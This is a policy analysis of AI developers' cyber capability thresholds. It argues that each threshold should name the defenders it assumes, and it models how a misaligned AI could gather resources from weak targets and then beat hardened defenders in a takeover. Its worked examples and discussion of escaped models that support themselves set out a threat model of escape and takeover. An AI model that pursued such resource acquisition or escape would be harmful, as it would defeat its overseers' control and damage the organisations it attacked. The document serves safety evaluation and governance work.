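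Basic precautions have still been enough for most organizations. Martin reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but said in November that good security practice could prevent nearly all of what it had seen. The attackers used cheap open models and ready-made hacking tools against familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. Many weak defenders could therefore protect themselves against ordinary crime without help from anyone more capable.

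The NCSC's count is less reassuring about takeover, because it includes only attacks that someone noticed, and attackers who can get in through a forgotten key have no reason to try anything harder. If every organization followed good practice, some attackers would give up, but others would switch to better methods. Zero Energy followed good practice in many respects, but GPT-6.2 Astra got through its defenses in all 12 attempts. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after AISI published that result on December 1, the NCSC called it "a significant step up in cyber capability." The NCSC advised organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Disconnecting a system that does not need to be online is one of the few measures on this list that a weak defender can take once and then leave alone.

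## How capability thresholds should name the defender they assume

When an organization takes an old system offline or installs patches within hours, an AI needs more skill to break in. The danger of a given level of skill therefore depends partly on the targets. AI developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they say stronger safeguards are due. Many of these thresholds do not specify whose defenses the AI would have to beat.

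A vague phrase in a company's safety framework can influence what the law requires. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of one such framework by the research group GovAI, developers' frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### The defenders in current thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares eight developers' hacking thresholds as of January. Only some of the thresholds mention the kind of target an AI would have to beat.

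| Threshold | Defender in the wording |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, Critical | "hardened targets" or "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" |
| Microsoft, Critical | "hardened targets," if the attacker is an expert |
| Magic | critical infrastructure, or a major government's classified information |
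| G42 | "unsecured or secured targets" |
| Amazon | none |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | none |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | none |

OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can create zero-day exploits of every degree of severity that work against many hardened critical systems. (A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

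Meta's wording is the most specific. Its example of a well-protected company has fully patched software and requires two-factor authentication. An evaluator could build a network to that description and test whether a model gets in. Meta also has a threshold for large-scale scams against individuals and companies, which includes no level of defense but comes closest to describing an acquisition step, because the money would come from many victims.

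G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, covers both unsecured and secured targets in one threshold. A model could meet that threshold by attacking only unsecured targets if the damage was severe enough.

Google DeepMind's threshold requires "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale." Uplift is the help an AI gives attackers beyond what they could already do. Amazon describes the attacker, someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, but not the defender. Both companies had human criminals in mind, and their descriptions are hard to apply to a misaligned AI that acts alone, since it has no person to help.

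Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* referred to an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks," without specifying the victims. The current version (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research, but none for hacking.

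The threshold for misaligned AI describes where the AI would start. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets." Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside major AI companies, where they would already be past some of the strongest defenses. For two of the other thresholds, Anthropic recommends security close to level 4 on RAND's scale. This specifies how strong the developer's own defenses should be, but not whose defenses the AI could beat.

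### How Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra shows how much can depend on the word "hardened." On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in the model, which it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, and had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

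Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, without waiting to settle the model's rating.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the evidence in more detail.

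- On ExploitBench, a test that asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI suspected that its training data had inflated the score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that.
- OpenAI built a newer version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws along the way.
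- Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
- It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

In the browser and operating system tests, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. The results are therefore good evidence that Astra could find and exploit new flaws without human help. They are weaker evidence that it could do so in "many" hardened critical systems, because the experts described success against only one browser and one operating system. The security company Irregular also saw successful attacks on phones and cloud databases, but none on what it called fully hardened targets.

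If OpenAI had taken "hardened" to mean "fully hardened," it could have left Astra at High and avoided the stricter duties. It chose the more cautious reading, which the UK AI Security Institute's network test later supported. Another company with a rival close behind might choose the less cautious reading. Jackson and colleagues criticize developers for using qualifiers such as "meaningful," "significant" and "reasonably" without defining them, because this lets a threshold shift as AI improves.

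On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe. The company was still working on a framework for these arguments. Anthropic's current policy also asks for arguments instead of fixed safety levels. But a safety case has the same gap if it concludes that an escaped model could not do much harm but doesn't say which targets could keep it out.

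### Calculating when each step becomes possible

As in the earlier test for sorting steps, suppose target i has a defense level dᵢ and holds an amount rᵢ of some resource. An AI at capability level c can now beat every target at level c or lower, so a tie goes to the attacker. The most it can obtain is then

R(c) = the sum of rᵢ over all targets with dᵢ ≤ c.

An acquisition step that needs an amount Q becomes possible at the lowest c for which R(c) is at least Q. A decisive step becomes possible when c reaches the highest dᵢ among the defenders the AI has to beat.

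For example, imagine 100 targets of three kinds.

| Number of targets | Defense level | Units held by each | Units held by the group | R(c) at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 36 |
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 200 | 236 |

An AI that needs 5 units can get them at level 2. One that needs 20 units has to reach level 5, because the weak targets hold only 6 in total, and one that needs 100 has to reach level 9.

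The average defense level is 3.6, which predicts none of these results. An AI can collect 5 units well before it reaches level 3.6, but at that level it is still far from being able to collect 20. Weighting the average by how much each target holds raises it to 8.3, which doesn't predict the results either. An AI can collect 20 units before it reaches level 8.3, but at that level it still can't collect 100.

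The capability needed for a decisive step has to be worked out separately. If the AI must beat three particular defenders, two at level 5 and one at level 9, it needs to reach level 9. If the level 9 defender is irrelevant, perhaps because it could not reverse a takeover, level 5 is enough. Weak targets elsewhere make no difference, however many there are, unless the AI can use what they hold to become stronger.

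Now suppose a government helps half of the 60 weak targets improve from level 2 to level 5. The other 30 hold only 3 units, so the AI now has to reach level 5 to collect 5 units. The average defense level rises only from 3.6 to 4.5. Improving 11 of the weak targets would have been enough to raise this threshold, since the remaining 49 would hold 4.9 units. The thresholds for 20 and 100 units do not change.

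The formula assumes that an AI always beats a target at or below its own level and never beats one above it. Without that assumption, the improvement looks less impressive. Suppose an AI at level 2 has a 10 percent chance against each target at level 5, that its attempts are independent, and that it can fail without consequences. After the government's program, it would collect 3 units from the remaining weak targets and an average of 3.3 from the others. It would reach 5 units about 82 percent of the time.

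An AI with a 10 percent chance of success against each target can still earn a reliable income by trying many targets. The same chance is much less useful for a decisive step if the AI has to beat one particular defender and gets only one attempt. Evaluators should therefore pay attention to low success rates when testing whether a model can gather resources. For a decisive step, they also need to know how many attempts the AI would get.

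### Two thresholds, each with a named class of defender

A single hacking threshold cannot cover attacks on both weak and hardened targets. If a developer sets it at the level of hardened targets, a model may be able to support itself outside the lab long before anyone treats it as dangerous. A model will cross a threshold set for weak targets early, and the developer will then have no stated point at which the danger to strong defenders becomes serious.

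OpenAI's framework mostly doesn't cover the acquisition steps. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists autonomous replication as a subject for research, so no threshold for it triggers safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the framework, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that only hacking has a threshold that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's wording for hackers' targets therefore also affects how it prepares for a model that acts on its own.

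Stein-Perlman raised this worry about the 2023 draft in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, arguing that an AI could "very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category," and invited counterarguments. OpenAI has since rewritten the thresholds, but the argument still applies to any framework whose top level requires an AI to beat hardened targets, because a takeover might begin with years of gathering resources from softer ones.

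In the break-in at Hugging Face, agents running on models below the top capability level reached the company's systems and caused serious harm. None of them ran on Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and no model had yet crossed the threshold for safeguards during development.

OpenAI responded by adding a lower trigger. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This standard is easy to apply, since a developer can compare two models on the same tests. But it doesn't specify what GPT-5.6 Sol can do against which targets, and that will change as targets improve their defenses.

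A pair of thresholds that name the defender might look like this:

- The acquisition threshold applies to a model that can, without human help, obtain 10,000 AI chips and keep them for a month, using only sellers and owners that follow basic security advice.
- The decisive threshold applies to a model that can take control of a fully patched research network with staff on watch day and night, starting without an account.

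The quantities are only examples, but an evaluator could test or at least estimate what both statements describe. They should also lead to different responses. Once a model can support itself on poorly guarded hardware, the most urgent task is to keep its weights in the lab, because an escaped copy might be very hard to remove. The developer would need isolated training systems and better protection for the weights, and cloud companies would need to know what kind of customer to look for.

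When a model reaches the decisive threshold, the developer should warn the defenders that the model could now beat. Naming a class of defender in the threshold makes this possible. If the class is "frontier AI labs," the developer knows whom to warn, and those labs can test the model against their own networks before anyone else gets access. A warning about "hardened targets" would leave each organization to guess whether it was one.

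Companies cannot test some of the decisive steps in a takeover. OpenAI, for example, cannot attack a military command network to find out whether Astra would succeed. Governments would have to run these tests on copies of their own systems and tell developers at least whether the model's attack succeeded. Until they do, a developer that claims its model could not defeat an army is relying on defenses it has not examined.

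### Why a threshold should expire

A model can cross a threshold without improving if its targets become easier to attack. Suppose a flaw in shared software lowers all 30 medium targets in the worked example from level 5 to level 2. An AI at level 2 could then collect 36 units instead of 6, and a step that needed 20 units would immediately become possible. A company that had tested the model the week before would have reported that this step was out of reach.

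Thresholds can also become outdated while defenses stay the same, because targets' holdings change. If every holding in the example tripled, as the world's stock of AI chips roughly did in 2025, the weak and medium targets together would have 108 units. An AI that needed 100 could then get them at level 5 instead of level 9. If its need tripled too, it would still have to reach level 9. An AI trying to keep pace with the leading labs would need more and more computing power, while one that only wanted to run a fixed number of copies could get enough more easily each year as holdings grew.

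Tests in 2026 suggest that a threshold could quickly become outdated. In April, the UK AI Security Institute said that Claude Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. This statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, is a good model for a threshold because it gives both the kind of defender and the attacker's starting point.

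Less than eight months later, on December 1, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardened network. OpenAI had released one of them, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, so at most about five months separated the weak-network result from the release of a model that could beat the hardened one. OpenAI's own ratings rose almost as fast. It released its first High model in February and gave its first Critical rating in September.

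Five months may not be enough time to respond. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs another three months to build new safeguards. If a model gains a new ability the day after a test, the safeguards could arrive almost six months later. The developer would therefore have to start building safeguards for hardened targets before its models could reliably beat weak ones. It would also need to prepare the next test in advance, since the institute's hardened network took five months to create.

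The interval is only one observation, and it compares models from two companies on two very different networks. The next interval could be longer, particularly if the remaining targets have staff who respond to attacks. But a developer cannot count on that when deciding how long a threshold should last. A developer that reviewed its threshold once a year would have missed the whole change between April and September.

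A reasonable rule would have each threshold lapse after three months unless the developer has checked it against current defenses. It should lapse sooner if a major flaw appears in software that the named class of defender uses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window," a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. If defenders use that period well, developers could also raise a threshold after a review and relax safeguards that are no longer needed.

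### Measuring a defense that has no single level

The worked example gives every target one number, but a real target may defend better against some attacks than others. A company may have very secure software but staff who are easily deceived over the phone. Suppose a target has level 9 against hacking and level 3 against deception, and an AI has level 5 at hacking and level 4 at deception. The AI succeeds if deceiving an employee is enough to get in, but fails if it must also break the software.

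The AI averages 4.5 and the target averages 6, so comparing averages would give the wrong answer for the easier case. The formula still works if evaluators add up the holdings of every target that a given AI can beat, by whatever route. But the targets then no longer form a single ranking. Two AIs with different skills could gather the same amount from different victims, and a threshold based on hacking tests would miss the one that was good at lying.

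Some developers already use measures that could help rank defenses. One of Meta's thresholds refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. Magic, an AI coding start-up, asks whether a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. RAND's levels similarly use attackers' budgets. These measures become less reliable as AI makes skilled work cheaper, but they can still show which of two targets is harder to break into.

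Few people know how real defenses are distributed, and organizations have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses. A developer could still sort targets into three or four classes and roughly estimate how much each class holds. The estimates would be crude, but developers now often use a word such as "hardened," which leaves readers to make the same estimates without any numbers.

### Rare attacks and ordinary ones

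Jackson and colleagues raise a different objection to building thresholds around the best-defended targets. They warn that developers pay too much attention to rare, extreme attacks and too little to the ordinary techniques that AI is already making cheaper. Their main example is Meta's threshold for taking over a fully patched company network. They considered such an attack unlikely in January 2026 because it would require progress in several abilities at once.

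That progress came quickly, and by December AI models had taken over Zero Energy, although that network was not fully patched. The threshold had seemed remote but proved useful within the year.

Their concern about ordinary attacks has held up better. They describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High about a year later. Under a framework that counted only attacks on hardened targets, AI would have seemed to pose little risk, even though it was already making it easier to take money from weaker ones.

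Jackson and colleagues recommend breaking thresholds into parts that developers can monitor together and connect to several scenarios. One way to do this would be to set separate thresholds for acquisition and decisive steps. The acquisition threshold would track common techniques such as phishing and stolen passwords. The decisive threshold would track rare attacks, which it would be a mistake to leave out because a takeover would itself be a rare and extreme event.

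They also object to treating a threshold as a yes-or-no line. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that lead into it. New evidence about one variable, such as a model's test results, changes the probabilities of the others. They use phishing as a case study and note that experts would have to supply many of the estimates where data are scarce.

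In the example of 100 targets, suppose test results leave a 60 percent chance that a model is at level 2, a 35 percent chance that it is at level 5 and a 5 percent chance that it is at level 9. The model can certainly collect 5 units, and there is a 40 percent chance that it can collect 20 and a 5 percent chance that it can collect 100. If the developer has promised to act whenever there is at least a 10 percent chance that the model can collect a given number of units, it should prepare for the loss of 20, although the model is most likely at level 2.

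OpenAI tightened security for Astra because it could not rule out Critical ability, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. But it did not say how likely Critical ability had to be before it would act, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would respond to the next model in the same way. Stating a probability would make this easier to check, as long as people did not mistake experts' guesses for measurements.

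### Enforcing more than one threshold

Developers have struggled to commit even to their existing thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It treats the whole industry's safety as a weakest-link problem, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

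More thresholds could make this worse, because each one requires tests and gives a company under pressure another definition to dispute. So the number should stay small, perhaps one acquisition threshold and one decisive threshold for hacking. A precise threshold is also easier for an outsider to enforce. An auditor can find out whether a model took over a fully patched network, but would struggle to check a company's claim that its model provides no "sufficient" uplift.

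Different people could also act on each threshold. A government could require cloud companies to check customers' identities once any model reached the acquisition threshold, even if the model's developer disagreed. The owners of the strongest systems could prepare for the decisive threshold without waiting for every developer to agree on a pause.

A last objection is that AI long ago crossed any threshold based on the weakest target. Some computers have no password, and even an unskilled hacker can get into them. Developers cannot use a threshold that every model exceeds to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

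Adding one unprotected laptop to the worked example would lower the minimum defense level to zero, which is a good reason to base the acquisition threshold on an amount instead of on the weakest target. If the laptop held 0.01 units, an AI would still have to reach level 2 to collect 5 units. It would take many such laptops to lower the acquisition threshold.

Current models may already be able to obtain enough resources for some early steps, such as keeping a few copies of themselves running. If so, the matching safeguards should apply to every new model from the start of training. This would be expensive and leave developers less computing power for research. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Developers would still need to measure how much more each new model could obtain, because a model that can pay for ten copies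 of itself calls for a different response from one that can pay for 100,000.
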